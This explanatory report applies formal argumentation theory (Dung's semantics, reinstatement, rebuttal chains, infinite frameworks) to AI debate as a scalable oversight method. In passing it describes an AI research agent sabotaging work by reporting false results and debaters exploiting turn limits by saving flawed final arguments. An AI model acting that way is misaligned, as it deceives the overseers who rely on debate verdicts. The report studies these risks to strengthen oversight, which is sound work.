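# When Chains of Rebuttal Between AI Debaters Settle on a Stable Verdict

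## AI debate as a graph of arguments and attacks

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily check. Two AI systems give answers to the same question, usually opposing ones, then take turns attacking each other's case and defending their own. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes debate as the leading protocol for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

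Formal argumentation theory is older than AI debate and was originally meant to model how people argue and to get computers to do the same. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung founded its abstract branch in 1995. He treated a dispute as a graph, with arguments as points and attacks as arrows, and defined which arguments a reasonable person could accept given the arrows. For AI debate, the theory offers a precise way to ask when a finite exchange of rebuttals reaches a verdict that no further rebuttal can overturn.

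### Why it matters where a debate ends

The simplest version of the game is zero-sum. Both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge sees the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won, following an instruction such as "reward whoever said the most useful true thing".

People can often judge an answer they could not have produced. When an answer is too complex for people to judge, a second AI system can point out a flaw in it. But the alleged flaw may be bogus, so the attack must itself be open to attack, and that second attack may need checking too. Irving and colleagues hypothesize that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they treat this as an empirical claim that could fail in a given setting.

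A verdict can also affect more than the question being debated, because developers can use it to train the debaters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes debates held during training, with the judge's decision as the reward from which both systems learn. The paper's example is an AI research agent that works inside an AI company and might sabotage the work by reporting false results. If the judge tends to stop one rebuttal too early, training rewards arguments that look good at that point, even if the next rebuttal would defeat them.

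In an example from Irving and colleagues, who is ahead depends on where the debate stops. The question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice takes the lead by replying that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob retakes it by replying that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. A judge who felt certain after the second statement would not have known about the passport problem, and one who felt certain after the third would not have known about the expedited service.

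Their stopping rule therefore ignores how sure the judge is. A debate ends when the debater whose turn it is resigns because it no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind. This is better than stopping as soon as the judge is confident, but it makes the ending depend on a debater's beliefs about the judge. A debater might resign because it failed to find a good reply that exists, or continue with a bad reply that happens to persuade the judge. The limit on the number of statements will also cut some debates off before anyone resigns.

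The vacation debate leaves out most of what bears on the question, such as Bali's nicer beaches or the fact that Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. This is deliberate. A debate follows a single line of argument, and a debater who abandons its line loses: if Alice had answered "Bali" with "wait, Hawaii", Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The full reason for a verdict is the tree of all points and counterpoints. The transcript is one path through that tree, and the hope is that a path chosen by two strong opponents is good evidence about the rest, in the way that one game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening moves were good. (Under idealised assumptions, a theorem about computational complexity backs this up.)

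The single path also makes judging feasible. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over a large pull request (a proposed change to a body of code). The reviewing system claims that a function returns a wrong value on some input. The coding system traces through the function to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library function; the coder cites the library's documentation; the reviewer answers that the production environment runs a different version from the one documented. A person can check the version in a minute without understanding the pull request. But the verdict on the whole pull request now depends on this last answer, and on there being no sixth move that would have changed its significance.

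### Four arguments about a patch

A smaller code review is enough to show how the formal theory represents such an exchange. A coding system has written a patch and claims that it is safe. A reviewing system claims that it isn't. They produce four arguments:

- A, from the coder: "the patch is safe, it passes all tests".
- B, from the reviewer, attacking A: "no test covers concurrent writes" (two processes writing to the same data at once).
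- C, from the coder, attacking B: "the new lock prevents concurrent writes".
- D, from the reviewer, attacking C: "the lock is released early on errors".

As a graph, this is four points in a row joined by three arrows, from D to C, from C to B and from B to A. No arrow points at D, and none leaves A. The reviewer's second argument, D, has no arrow to A, the claim the reviewer wants to refute, and affects it only through C and B.

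### Which arguments can stand together

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defines an argumentation framework as a pair, $(AR, attacks)$, where $AR$ is a set of arguments and $attacks$ is a set of ordered pairs of them. If the pair $(B, A)$ is in the second set, then B attacks A. For the patch, $AR$ is $\{A, B, C, D\}$ and $attacks$ is $\{(B,A), (C,B), (D,C)\}$. A set of arguments attacks an argument if at least one of its members does. Three notions build on this:

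- A set is conflict-free if no member attacks another member or itself.
- A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. (In Dung's wording, the argument is "acceptable with respect to" the set.)
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

The set $\{C\}$ defends A, because B is the only attacker of A and C attacks B. The set $\{B, C\}$ is not conflict-free, because C attacks B. The set $\{A, D\}$ is conflict-free even though the two arguments come from opposite sides, because neither attacks the other. Defence alone is a weak condition, since C defends A even if nothing defends C. Admissibility is stricter because the defenders must be defended too. The motivating idea is that a rational agent accepts an argument only if it can answer every attack on that argument using other things it accepts.

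There are usually several admissible sets, and the empty set is always one of them. A semantics, in this field, is a rule that picks out some sets as the ones a person may accept as a whole. The chosen sets are called extensions. Dung defines four kinds:

- A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. It fits an agent who believes everything that the agent can defend.
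- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension, and each framework has exactly one. To build it in a finite framework, start with the arguments that have no attackers, add every argument that these defend, and repeat until nothing new comes in. In symbols, let $F(S)$ be the set of all arguments that $S$ defends; the grounded extension is the smallest set for which $F(S) = S$.
- A preferred extension is a maximal admissible set, meaning that no larger admissible set contains it. Every framework has at least one, though it may be empty.
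- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Some frameworks have none. The simplest case is a single argument that attacks itself: the set containing it has an internal conflict, and the empty set attacks nothing.

Every stable extension is preferred and every preferred extension is complete, but neither statement holds in reverse.

Labels express the same thing argument by argument, which is often easier to follow. An argument is *in* if all its attackers are out, so an argument without attackers is in. It is *out* if at least one attacker is in. Otherwise it is *undecided*, meaning that none of its attackers is in and at least one is undecided. Each labelling of the whole graph that follows these rules corresponds to one complete extension, the set of arguments labelled in. The grounded extension comes from the labelling with the fewest arguments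 in, a preferred extension from one with as many in as possible, and a stable extension from one with none undecided. An undecided argument still prevents any argument it attacks from being in.

When a semantics allows several extensions, an argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one of them and sceptically accepted if it belongs to all of them. Prakken (2025), in the course reader *Computational Argumentation*, thinks the right choice between the two attitudes depends on the application. A court deciding on guilt should reason sceptically, while a software agent with two conflicting goals may do well to reason credulously and achieve one of them. Approving a patch to a live system seems closer to the court's decision, which favours sceptical reasoning.

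The patch graph is too simple to show how far these definitions can diverge. *On the Intertranslatability of Argumentation Semantics* (Dvořák and Woltran, 2011) gives a framework of five arguments, v, w, x, y and z, that does. Both v and x attack w, x and y attack each other, and y attacks z, which also attacks itself.

| Semantics | Extensions | Credulously accepted | Sceptically accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
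| Grounded | {v} | v | v |
| Complete | {v}, {v, x}, {v, y} | v, x, y | v |
| Preferred | {v, x}, {v, y} | v, x, y | v |
| Stable | {v, y} | v, y | v, y |

Nothing attacks v, so v is always accepted and w is always rejected. The grounded extension leaves x, y and z undecided. The preferred semantics allows either x or y. The stable semantics allows only y, because a stable extension has to attack every argument outside itself, and y is the only argument other than z that attacks z. This seems hard to defend as a way of judging a debate, because the choice between x and y, which have nothing wrong with them, depends on an argument that nobody could accept.

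The status of y also shows that we can't say who won a debate until we choose a semantics and an attitude, credulous or sceptical. On the same record, y is not accepted under the grounded semantics, is credulously but not sceptically accepted under the preferred semantics, and is sceptically accepted under the stable semantics. However, if a framework has no stable extension, every argument in it is trivially sceptically accepted under the stable semantics, because there is no extension that leaves it out. Prakken declines to call any one semantics right and prefers to speak of different senses in which an argument can be justified.

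### Three meanings of "stable"

The literature uses "stable" in three senses. Dung's notion of a *stable extension* concerns only the arguments already made. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly and Rossit, 2020) calls an argument's status stable if no future argument can change it, which this report calls a *settled verdict*. In one of the paper's examples, an argument belongs to a stable extension but loses its place when a new argument arrives, so belonging to a stable extension does not guarantee a settled verdict. Work on debate protocols, including that of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, calls the breakdown of a claim into sub-claims stable if small errors in the sub-claims have only small effects on the main claim. This report calls that *low sensitivity*. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a claim that holds if most published papers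 support it. If 50 out of 99 papers do, one bad paper overturns the claim. If two thirds do, a sixth of all the papers would have to be bad to overturn it.

### What the graph leaves out

Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin divide formal argumentation into three steps: constructing the arguments and attacks, working out which arguments are acceptable, and working out which conclusions follow. Dung's definitions cover only the second step. In an AI debate, a person or a model has to carry out the first step by turning a transcript into a graph, which loses a good deal of the transcript's content.

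The first thing the graph leaves out is the content of the arguments. Prakken distinguishes attacks on a premise, on a conclusion, and on the inference between them. B attacks an inference. According to B, the patch does pass all tests, but passing them is not enough. C is similar, since in C the tests do have a gap, but the gap does not matter. D instead attacks C's claim that the lock works. The graph shows all three attacks as identical arrows. An engineer might add that releasing a lock early is itself a defect, and so a direct objection to A. The graph contains that objection only if whoever draws it adds an arrow from D to A.

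The graph also leaves out the strength of arguments. For Prakken, an attack establishes only that two arguments conflict, and a further judgment determines whether it succeeds. At the least, the attacking argument must not be weaker than its target. His opening example is a dispute over whether newspapers may report on a politician's illness. One side appeals to privacy and the other to the public's interest in a cabinet minister's health. Both sides accept both principles, so neither argument prevails until the first side argues that this illness is unlikely to affect the minister's work and that privacy should therefore take priority. This third argument ranks the first two, and it can itself be attacked.

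The vacation debate has the same feature, though less obviously. Alaska and Bali exclude each other, so each option attacks the other. Bob was ahead after two statements only because the judge liked the sound of somewhere warm, and that preference turned the mutual attack into a one-way attack on Alaska. Dung's definitions apply only after all such decisions have been made. An arrow in a framework represents an attack that succeeds whenever the attacker is accepted, so an attack cannot partly succeed (other theories give arguments numerical strengths instead).

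The graph also can't show one argument supporting another, because attack is its only relation. The tests support the claim that the patch is safe, but that support is inside A, and the definitions don't take an argument's contents into account. If the coder offered a second, independent reason to think the patch is safe, it would appear as a new point with no arrow to A, and A's label would stay the same. A person weighing the evidence would probably count the second reason in the patch's favor. Irving and colleagues describe a related difficulty with debate itself. A debater normally needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, but when a case combines many weak pieces of evidence, refuting one may prove little. They suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only for being overstated.

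Looking at arguments one at a time can also hide a conclusion that every preferred extension supports. In an example from Prakken, Brigt Rykkje was born in Holland but has a Norwegian name, so one argument is that Rykkje is Dutch and a rival argument is that Rykkje is Norwegian. Either nationality is a reason to expect that Rykkje likes ice skating. No single argument for this conclusion appears in every preferred extension, but each preferred extension contains one. A judge can therefore accept the conclusion about ice skating even though neither argument about nationality wins.

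Dung's theory takes the arrows as given, so it does not specify who decides whether an attack succeeds. In the game of Irving and colleagues, the judge sees the finished debate and names a winner, without having to rule on each rebuttal. Some of those rulings would be easy, since anyone can check whether the test suite covers concurrent writes or look up a library version. Deciding whether the missing test is a good enough reason to doubt the patch takes judgment, and the arrow from B to A records that judgment. If the judge gets it wrong, the labels follow correctly from the wrong graph, and switching to another semantics does not correct the arrow.

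## Reinstatement and the advantage of the last word

Once someone has drawn arrows to show which arguments attack which, working out which ones survive is mechanical. Dung starts from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and illustrates it with a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says their governments can't negotiate because the second speaker's government doesn't recognise the first's. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. Each argument now attacks the other, and neither speaker can make the accusation without also admitting to it. Then the first adds that the second speaker's government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. Nothing attacks this last statement, so it defeats the second speaker's reply and the original accusation stands again. Reinstatement is this return of an argument after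 its attacker is defeated.

### Building up from unattacked arguments

Dung turns the saying into the characteristic function, the $F$ from the definition of the grounded extension. $F(S)$ is the set of all arguments that $S$ defends.

The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only those arguments that have no attackers. In the patch debate that is D alone ("the lock is released early on errors"). Applying $F$ repeatedly gives:

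- $F(\emptyset) = \{D\}$
- $F(\{D\}) = \{B, D\}$, because C is the only attacker of B, and D attacks C
- $F(\{B, D\}) = \{B, D\}$

The third application changes nothing, so $\{B, D\}$ is the grounded extension. Since D attacks C and B attacks A, both of the coder's arguments are out, including the claim that the patch is safe.

The process can't go back and forth, because the sets only grow. Adding arguments to $S$ never removes any of its attacks, so it never removes anything from $F(S)$. The empty set is contained in $F(\emptyset)$, and applying $F$ to both shows that $F(\emptyset)$ is contained in $F(F(\emptyset))$, and so on. Each round before the process stops adds at least one argument, so a framework with $n$ arguments takes at most $n$ rounds. A chain takes about half that many, because each new argument also defeats the one it attacks.

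The same reasoning shows why the grounded extension is the cautious choice, because every complete extension contains it. Let $E$ be any complete extension, so that $F(E) = E$. Since $E$ contains the empty set, it also contains $F(\emptyset)$, then $F(F(\emptyset))$, and so on up to the grounded extension.

Starting from the empty set prevents an argument from in effect reinstating itself. This could otherwise happen when two arguments attack each other, because the set containing just one of them defends that argument. Prakken gives the risk of self-reinstatement as the reason for taking the smallest set that $F$ leaves unchanged. With only those two arguments, $F(\emptyset)$ is empty, so the iteration stops at once with neither accepted.

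### When every semantics agrees

Dung also proved that, under one condition, the choice between semantics makes no difference. For a finite framework, the condition is that there are no cycles, meaning that no path of attacks leads from an argument back to itself. Such a framework has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. (The original theorem covers infinite frameworks too, and forbids any endless sequence in which each argument attacks the one before it. In a finite framework an endless sequence has to repeat an argument, which makes a cycle.)

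To prove this, let $G$ be the grounded extension, and suppose some argument X is outside $G$ and $G$ doesn't attack it. Since $G$ contains every argument it defends, it doesn't defend X, so X has an attacker Y that $G$ doesn't attack. Y is also outside $G$, because otherwise $G$ would attack X. By the same reasoning, Y has an attacker that is outside $G$ and that $G$ doesn't attack, and so on without end. This is impossible in a finite framework without cycles, so $G$ attacks every argument outside itself, which makes it stable. Any complete extension $E$ contains $G$. If $E$ contained any other argument, $G$ would attack it, and $E$ would not be conflict-free. So $E = G$. Since preferred and stable extensions are always complete, $G$ is the only preferred extension and the only stable one.

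In Dvořák and Woltran's five-argument example, which had a mutual attack and a self-attack, whether y was accepted depended on the semantics. When attacks form no cycles, the semantics agree, and credulous and sceptical acceptance are the same.

A debate transcript often meets the condition automatically, because no cycle can form if each statement attacks only earlier ones. Rival answers such as Alaska and Bali are an exception, since they attack each other unless the judge prefers one of them. The absence of cycles is sufficient for a single complete extension, but not necessary. Dung's quarrelling speakers attack each other's arguments, yet the final remark about terrorism leaves only one complete extension.

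### Solving a debate backwards

For a tree of rebuttals, the labelling is the same calculation that game theorists use to solve a two-player game by working backwards from the end. *On the Structure of Game Provenance and its Applications* (Bowers, Xia and Ludäscher, 2024) describes a game in which two players take turns pushing a pebble along the arrows of a graph, and a player who can't move loses. A position without moves is therefore lost for the player whose turn it is. Any other position is won if at least one move leads to a lost position, and lost if every move leads to a won one. Applying these rules repeatedly labels more positions until nothing changes. Any position still unlabelled is a draw, because both players can keep playing forever without losing.

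Ludäscher and Xia (2023), in *Games and Argumentation*, point out that the rule for winning positions and the rule for defeated arguments are the same rule with different names:

$$\text{win}(X) \leftarrow \text{move}(X, Y),\ \neg\,\text{win}(Y)$$

$$\text{defeated}(X) \leftarrow \text{attacks}(Y, X),\ \neg\,\text{defeated}(Y)$$

An argument is defeated if some undefeated argument attacks it, just as a position in a game is won if some move leads to a position that isn't won. When a debate is treated as such a game, players move from an argument to one of its attackers, against the direction of the attack arrows, so the player to move must find a rebuttal. A lost position therefore corresponds to an argument that is in, a won position to one that is out, and a drawn position to one that is undecided.

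In the patch debate, the pebble starts on A with the reviewer to move. It goes to B, then C, then D, where the coder has no move and loses. Working backwards, D is lost for the player about to move at step 0, C is won at step 1, B is lost at step 2 and A is won at step 3. The reviewer can force a win from A, so A is out. The step number is also the length of the game from that position if the winner tries to finish quickly and the loser tries to delay. Each application of $F$ does two of these steps. It rules out the arguments attacked by those already in, then finds the arguments whose attackers are all out.

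In a tree, an argument can have more than one attacker. Suppose the reviewer could also have attacked A with P, "the patch slows down every read", and the coder has a conclusive reply Q, "the benchmarks show no slowdown". Then Q is in and P is out, but A is still out because B succeeds. One successful attack is enough to show that an argument is out, so showing that it is in requires answering every attack.

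But a single-path debate might never reach B. If the reviewer opens with P, the coder replies with Q, and the reviewer has nothing to add, the transcript shows A surviving. Bowers and colleagues would call P a blunder, a move that gives away a won position, and they leave blunders out when they explain why a position has its value. A transcript can't leave them out, because it contains whatever the debaters said. Irving and colleagues hope that one path is good evidence about the whole tree. By backward induction, the two agree if the side with a winning strategy follows it. If that side blunders and its opponent takes advantage, the path gives the wrong answer.

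### Counting rebuttals

For a single chain there is an even simpler method. Call the first claim $A_0$ and let each argument $A_{i+1}$ attack $A_i$, ending with $A_n$. Nothing attacks $A_n$, so it is in. That puts $A_{n-1}$ out, which puts $A_{n-2}$ in, and the labels alternate all the way back. The first claim is in exactly when $n$, the number of rebuttals after it, is even. In the patch debate, the verdict depends on where the chain stops:

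| Last statement | Rebuttals after A | Label of A | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the patch passes all tests | 0 | in | coder |
| B: no test covers concurrent writes | 1 | out | reviewer |
| C: the lock prevents them | 2 | in | coder |
| D: the lock is released early | 3 | out | reviewer |

Dung says that an argument indirectly attacks another if a path with an odd number of arrows leads from the first to the second, and indirectly defends it if the number is even. So D indirectly attacks A, and C indirectly defends it. If the graph branches and rejoins, one argument can do both. Suppose D attacked B as well as C. Then D would reach A by a path of three arrows and a path of two, so it would both indirectly attack and indirectly defend A. The labelling would still be unambiguous, with D in, B and C out, and A in.

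The parity rule creates a problem for any debate with a fixed limit on statements. If each statement is a successful attack on the one before, whoever speaks last wins, whatever the topic. A limit of three statements hands the patch debate to the coder and a limit of four hands it to the reviewer, so anyone who knows the limit can predict the winner before the debate starts. Every change of the limit by one reverses the result. (Theories that give arguments numerical strengths soften this, and in an endless chain there is no last argument to count from.)

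In practice, a judge can refuse to count a bad rebuttal as an attack, which removes its arrow and reverses the labels of the statements before it. How much the limit matters therefore depends on how well the judge can assess a statement without help. The last statement is the hardest to assess because it is the only one the opponent could not criticise. A debater who knows no reply can follow has a reason to save a plausible but flawed argument for the end.

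### Out of replies or out of time

A debate can end because nobody has a reply or because it has reached its turn limit. Both endings leave the same graph, in which nothing attacks the last argument, so the labelling treats them alike. The philosopher John Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* distinguishes between justification, which can rest on the reasoning an agent has done so far, and warrant, which is "justification in the limit", after all possible relevant reasoning. If D has no answer, no reply to D will change the label on A. But if the coder had an answer and no turn left to give it, the label reflects only the reasoning so far.

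A cautious judge could label the last argument undecided whenever the limit ended the debate. In a chain this makes every argument undecided, because an argument whose only attacker is undecided is undecided too. These labels don't overstate what the debate settled, but they give developers no verdict to use as a reward in training. A tree can still produce a verdict in some cases. If the coder has already conceded a separate objection to A, A is out regardless of what anyone might have said in reply to D.

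Having the last word does not necessarily win people over. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 participants each read one debate between two language models about who committed the crime in a detective story. Each side gave an opening, an argument and a rebuttal. The same side went second each time and so had the last word, but the rules barred both sides from introducing new evidence in the rebuttals. The study mainly tested rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding, but 72 participants read debates without them, and 71% of those participants sided with the first speaker. Across all the debates, participants picked the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

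These figures are weaker evidence about speaking order than they look, because the study used only four stories and kept the same speaking order throughout each one. Comparing 63% with 41% therefore also compares two pairs of stories, and accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across stories. To isolate the effect of order, the experimenters would have had to swap the speakers within a story.

*When Order Matters* (2026) describes groups of one strong and two weak language models that speak in turn, with the majority answer taken as the group's. The strong model had more influence when it spoke first than when it spoke last, and the group was also more accurate when it spoke first. No judge weighed rebuttals, so the study bears only loosely on AI debate. Still, these results suggest that having the last word, though an advantage in the formal labelling, does not necessarily make a side more persuasive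 and could make it less so.

### Does defeating a rebuttal restore the claim?

Everything so far assumes that an argument returns once its attackers are defeated. Yu, van der Torre and Markovich, in *Thirteen Challenges in Formal and Computational Argumentation*, explain this assumption with what researchers call the gunfight rules, under which you stay alive exactly when all your attackers are dead and die exactly when at least one is alive. The comparison is imperfect because defeating a rebuttal brings back the argument it attacked, while shooting a gunman doesn't bring back his victims.

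In *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation*, Caminada defends the assumption by treating the rules for the labels "in" and "out" as two postulates, or general requirements for any acceptable labelling. A person whose labels satisfy both postulates can defend each label from their own position. Others may disagree with that position, but they can't show that it is internally inconsistent.

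The controversial requirement is that an argument must be labelled "in" whenever all its attackers are labelled "out". Jakobovits and Vermeir keep only the converse, that if an argument is "in", its attackers must be "out". Caminada objects that an argument with no attackers would then not have to be "in", although Jakobovits and Vermeir partly fix this with a further condition on labellings.

Jakobovits and Vermeir support their approach with examples. In one, argument A is that the bacteria in a patient's blood are of type Y because they aren't of type X, and argument B is the reverse. Both attack C, that the patient has no bacterial infection and antibiotics are unnecessary. C attacks D, that a doctor should prescribe antibiotics. D seems right, since the patient has an infection either way. Caminada answers with a criminal case that has the same attack graph. A is one witness's statement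 that the suspect stabbed the victim, B is another witness's statement that the suspect shot the victim, C is that the suspect is innocent, and D is that the suspect should go to jail. Here D seems wrong, because two witnesses who contradict each other are a poor basis for a conviction.

Any rule that depends only on the arrows must treat the two cases alike, so an intuition about either one can't show which rule is right. Caminada concludes that general postulates are a better foundation than examples. This seems correct as a criticism of arguing from single cases, but it doesn't remove the need for intuition, since part of Caminada's case for the postulates is that they are more intuitive.

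The best-known objections to reinstatement are in John Horty's *Argument construction and reinstatement in logics for defeasible reasoning* (2001). Prakken sets out Horty's examples and replies to them in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*. The simplest example has three arguments: Tweety flies because it is a bird, Tweety doesn't fly because it is a penguin, and Tweety flies because it is a magic penguin. Each more specific argument defeats the one before, so the third reinstates the first. The first argument's conclusion is correct, but the reason it gives is wrong.

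One could live with that if the conclusion always came out right, but a second example shows that it doesn't:

- A: Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires.
- B: New Microsoft employees tend to have less than half a million.
- C: New Microsoft employees in department X have at least half a million.

For a new employee in department X, argument C defeats B and so reinstates A, whose conclusion is that the employee is a millionaire. Nothing supports that conclusion, since C supports only the claim that the employee has half a million.

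Horty rejects only what Prakken calls direct reinstatement, in which all three arguments conflict in their final conclusions. Reinstatement is indirect when the third argument attacks an intermediate step of the second. For example, someone argues that Tweety flies because it is a bird, and someone else objects that they saw Tweety and it is a penguin. If they saw it during a blizzard, the sighting is unreliable and the original argument is good again. The patch debate is closer to indirect reinstatement. D removes the coder's reason for thinking that the gap in the tests is harmless, so the gap counts against the patch again, without D offering a new reason for B's conclusion.

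Prakken agrees that the Microsoft conclusion is wrong but blames the modelling. The three-argument chain leaves out the fact that new employees are an exception to the generalisation about employees. If that fact is added as a fourth argument, E, which attacks A, then A stays out, because C defeats B but not E. C is in, so the employee has at least half a million, and the postulates still hold.

The same repair works for a more complicated example. Larry is a public defender who rents in Brentwood. Lawyers and Brentwood residents tend to be rich, but public defenders and Brentwood tenants don't. The public defender argument defeats the lawyer argument but is in a standoff with the resident argument. Likewise, the tenant argument defeats the resident argument but is in a standoff with the lawyer argument. Every argument is attacked, so the grounded extension is empty. Horty would discard weak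 arguments as they come up, before they can interfere with others. Prakken instead adds two arguments, that public defenders are exceptional lawyers and that tenants are exceptional residents. These defeat both arguments that Larry is rich, so both arguments that he isn't are then in the grounded extension.

Prakken also gives cases with the same structure as Horty's in which the first argument should return. John says that the suspect stabbed the victim. Bob, a more credible witness, says that the suspect didn't kill the victim. Al, more credible still, says that the suspect did. With Bob overruled, it seems reasonable to believe John about the stabbing. In a sentencing example, theft carries up to six years, theft out of poverty no more than three, and theft during riots more than four, with each rule taking priority over the one before. Someone who steals out of poverty during a riot should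 get between four and six years, so the first rule's six-year limit applies again. A logic without direct reinstatement would get both cases wrong.

The objection persists in Bodanza and Alessio (2014), who accept reinstatement in Dung's quarrel about negotiations but cite the magic penguin as a reason not to treat it as a general principle. Prakken's reply is convincing on the individual cases, but if a modeller can always add an argument when the result looks wrong, no example can ever count against reinstatement. Prakken recognises this danger, warns against adjusting a model just to get the desired outcome, and asks for general principles for choosing the right model. A plausible principle for statistics is that information about a narrower class blocks conflicting information about the wider class that contains it. In the sentencing example, the reasons outweigh each other without blocking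 each other, so the first can be reinstated.

A debate judge therefore can't rely on counting rebuttals alone. The witness case and the Microsoft case each have a claim followed by two rebuttals, so the parity rule restores the first claim in both. That result is correct for John's testimony but wrong for the new employee's wealth. To tell the cases apart, the judge has to notice that the middle statement about new employees also introduces an exception that the final statement leaves in place.

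## Rebuttal without end

Every chain so far has had a last argument from which the labelling could start, but some disputes have none. Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues (2013), in *Automata for Infinite Argumentation Structures*, mention the puzzle of the chicken and the egg, where each argument that one came first invites a counterargument for the other. Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter's logic-based system shortens the dispute by excluding any argument whose premises have all appeared earlier in the same line, but they admit that the underlying argumentation is still "infinite and unresolved". Baroni and colleagues also expect endless exchanges between self-interested software agents with no central coordination, a situation close to that of two AI debaters each trying to win.

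### A chain with no last argument

If the chain in which each $A_{i+1}$ attacks $A_i$ continues forever, every argument has an attacker, so the empty set defends nothing. Therefore $F(\emptyset)$ is empty, and so is the grounded extension.

The labelling rules allow two other outcomes. The first accepts all the even-numbered arguments, $\{A_0, A_2, A_4, \ldots\}$. This set is a stable extension because attacks only run between neighbours, so none of its members attack each other, and every odd-numbered argument has an even-numbered attacker. The odd-numbered arguments form a second stable extension for the same reason. The first claim is in under one and out under the other. There are no further possibilities, because once any argument is in, its neighbours must be out, their neighbours must be in, and so on along the chain.

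Two arguments that attack each other give the same three results: accept neither, accept the first or accept the second. Dung's example is Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist as a Quaker and presumably not one as a Republican. A judge can see the whole of a mutual attack in two statements, and so can declare a deadlock. But an endless chain never repeats itself, so no transcript can show all of it. Any transcript is a finite chain with a definite winner, and by the parity rule the winner changes with every new statement.

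Whether $A_0$ belongs to any extension also depends on the entire chain. *Complexity in Finitary Argumentation* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) uses an endless chain in one of its proofs and adds some arguments that attack themselves. Suppose one of these also attacks $A_{100}$ and $A_{101}$. Nobody can accept it, because it attacks itself, or answer it, because nothing else attacks it. Its targets include an even-numbered and an odd-numbered argument, so it rules out both of the stable extensions. No argument from $A_0$ to $A_{101}$ now belongs to any admissible set, and a judge who stopped after 50 statements would have seen no sign of this.

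### Finitely many attackers

A framework can be infinite without anyone arguing forever. Caminada points out that a system that can argue from classical logic has infinitely many arguments, because there are infinitely many tautologies. The number of attackers each argument has matters more. Dung calls a framework finitary if every argument in it has finitely many attackers. The endless chain is finitary, since each argument in it has one attacker.

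In a finitary framework, every argument in the grounded extension enters at some finite stage of the construction. To see why, let $F^n(\emptyset)$ be the result of applying $F$ to the empty set $n$ times, and let $U$ be the union of these sets. Suppose $U$ defends an argument X. X has finitely many attackers, so we can choose finitely many members of $U$ that together attack all of them. Arguments never drop out once they enter, so some stage $n$ contains all the chosen defenders, and X enters by stage $n+1$. X is therefore already in $U$. Applying $F$ to $U$ adds nothing new, so $U$ is the grounded extension.

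In a debate, therefore, if a claim enters at stage $n$, its defender can answer every line of attack within $2(n-1)$ further statements.

The proof fails when an argument has infinitely many attackers, because an infinite set of stage numbers may have no largest member. *ω-Groundedness of argumentation and completeness of grounded dialectical proof procedures* gives an example. Take arguments $C_0, C_1, C_2, \ldots$ in which each attacks the next, and every odd-numbered one also attacks a separate argument, Z. Since $C_0$ has no attacker, it enters at stage 1. $C_2$ then enters at stage 2, $C_4$ at stage 3, and so on. All the odd-numbered arguments are therefore out, so Z belongs to the grounded extension. But no finite stage contains a defence against all of Z's attackers, so Z enters only after every finite stage, when $F$ is applied once more to everything collected so far.

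When the example is played out as a debate, every line ends in Z's favour, but no turn limit is long enough for all of them. If the opponent objects to Z with $C_1$, the defender replies with $C_0$ and wins. If the opponent objects with $C_{101}$, the defender also wins, but only after the two sides have made 102 statements. Even with infinitely many attackers, Z would enter at stage 2 if each objection had its own unanswerable reply, because all the replies would enter at stage 1.

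Dung left open how far past the finite stages the construction might have to go. Andrews and San Mauro (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks*, settled the question for frameworks whose arguments can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity, and for every countable ordinal, some such framework needs exactly that many stages. The proof turns a tree into a framework in which the claim at the root is in the grounded extension exactly when the tree has no infinite path, meaning that every line of rebuttal eventually ends, however long it is.

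### What a finite search can confirm

To find out whether an argument belongs to the grounded extension of an infinite framework, a computer program first needs a way to list each argument's attackers. Knowing that there are finitely many is not enough, as Andrews and San Mauro show with an example based on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will ever stop. If program $m$ stops when given $m$ as input, argument $m$ has one attacker, whose number is the step at which the program stops. Otherwise, argument $m$ has no attackers. Each argument therefore has at most one attacker, but no general method can tell whether it has any. A judge faces a similar difficulty in telling whether a statement that has so far gone unanswered will ever be rebutted.

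If the program can list attackers, it can search stage by stage. In *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks*, Xu and Luo (2026) explain why each step of the search ends. To check whether X is in at stage $n$, the program lists X's attackers and their attackers, then checks whether each attacker of X is itself attacked by an argument that was in at stage $n-1$. The lists are finite and the program goes back only $n$ stages, so it always gets a yes or a no. It can then try $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. The search stops if X is in the grounded extension and runs forever otherwise.

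Andrews and San Mauro proved that grounded acceptance in these frameworks is $\Sigma^0_1$-complete, so it is exactly as hard as the halting problem. A finite computation can confirm that an argument is accepted, but no general procedure can confirm every case of non-acceptance.

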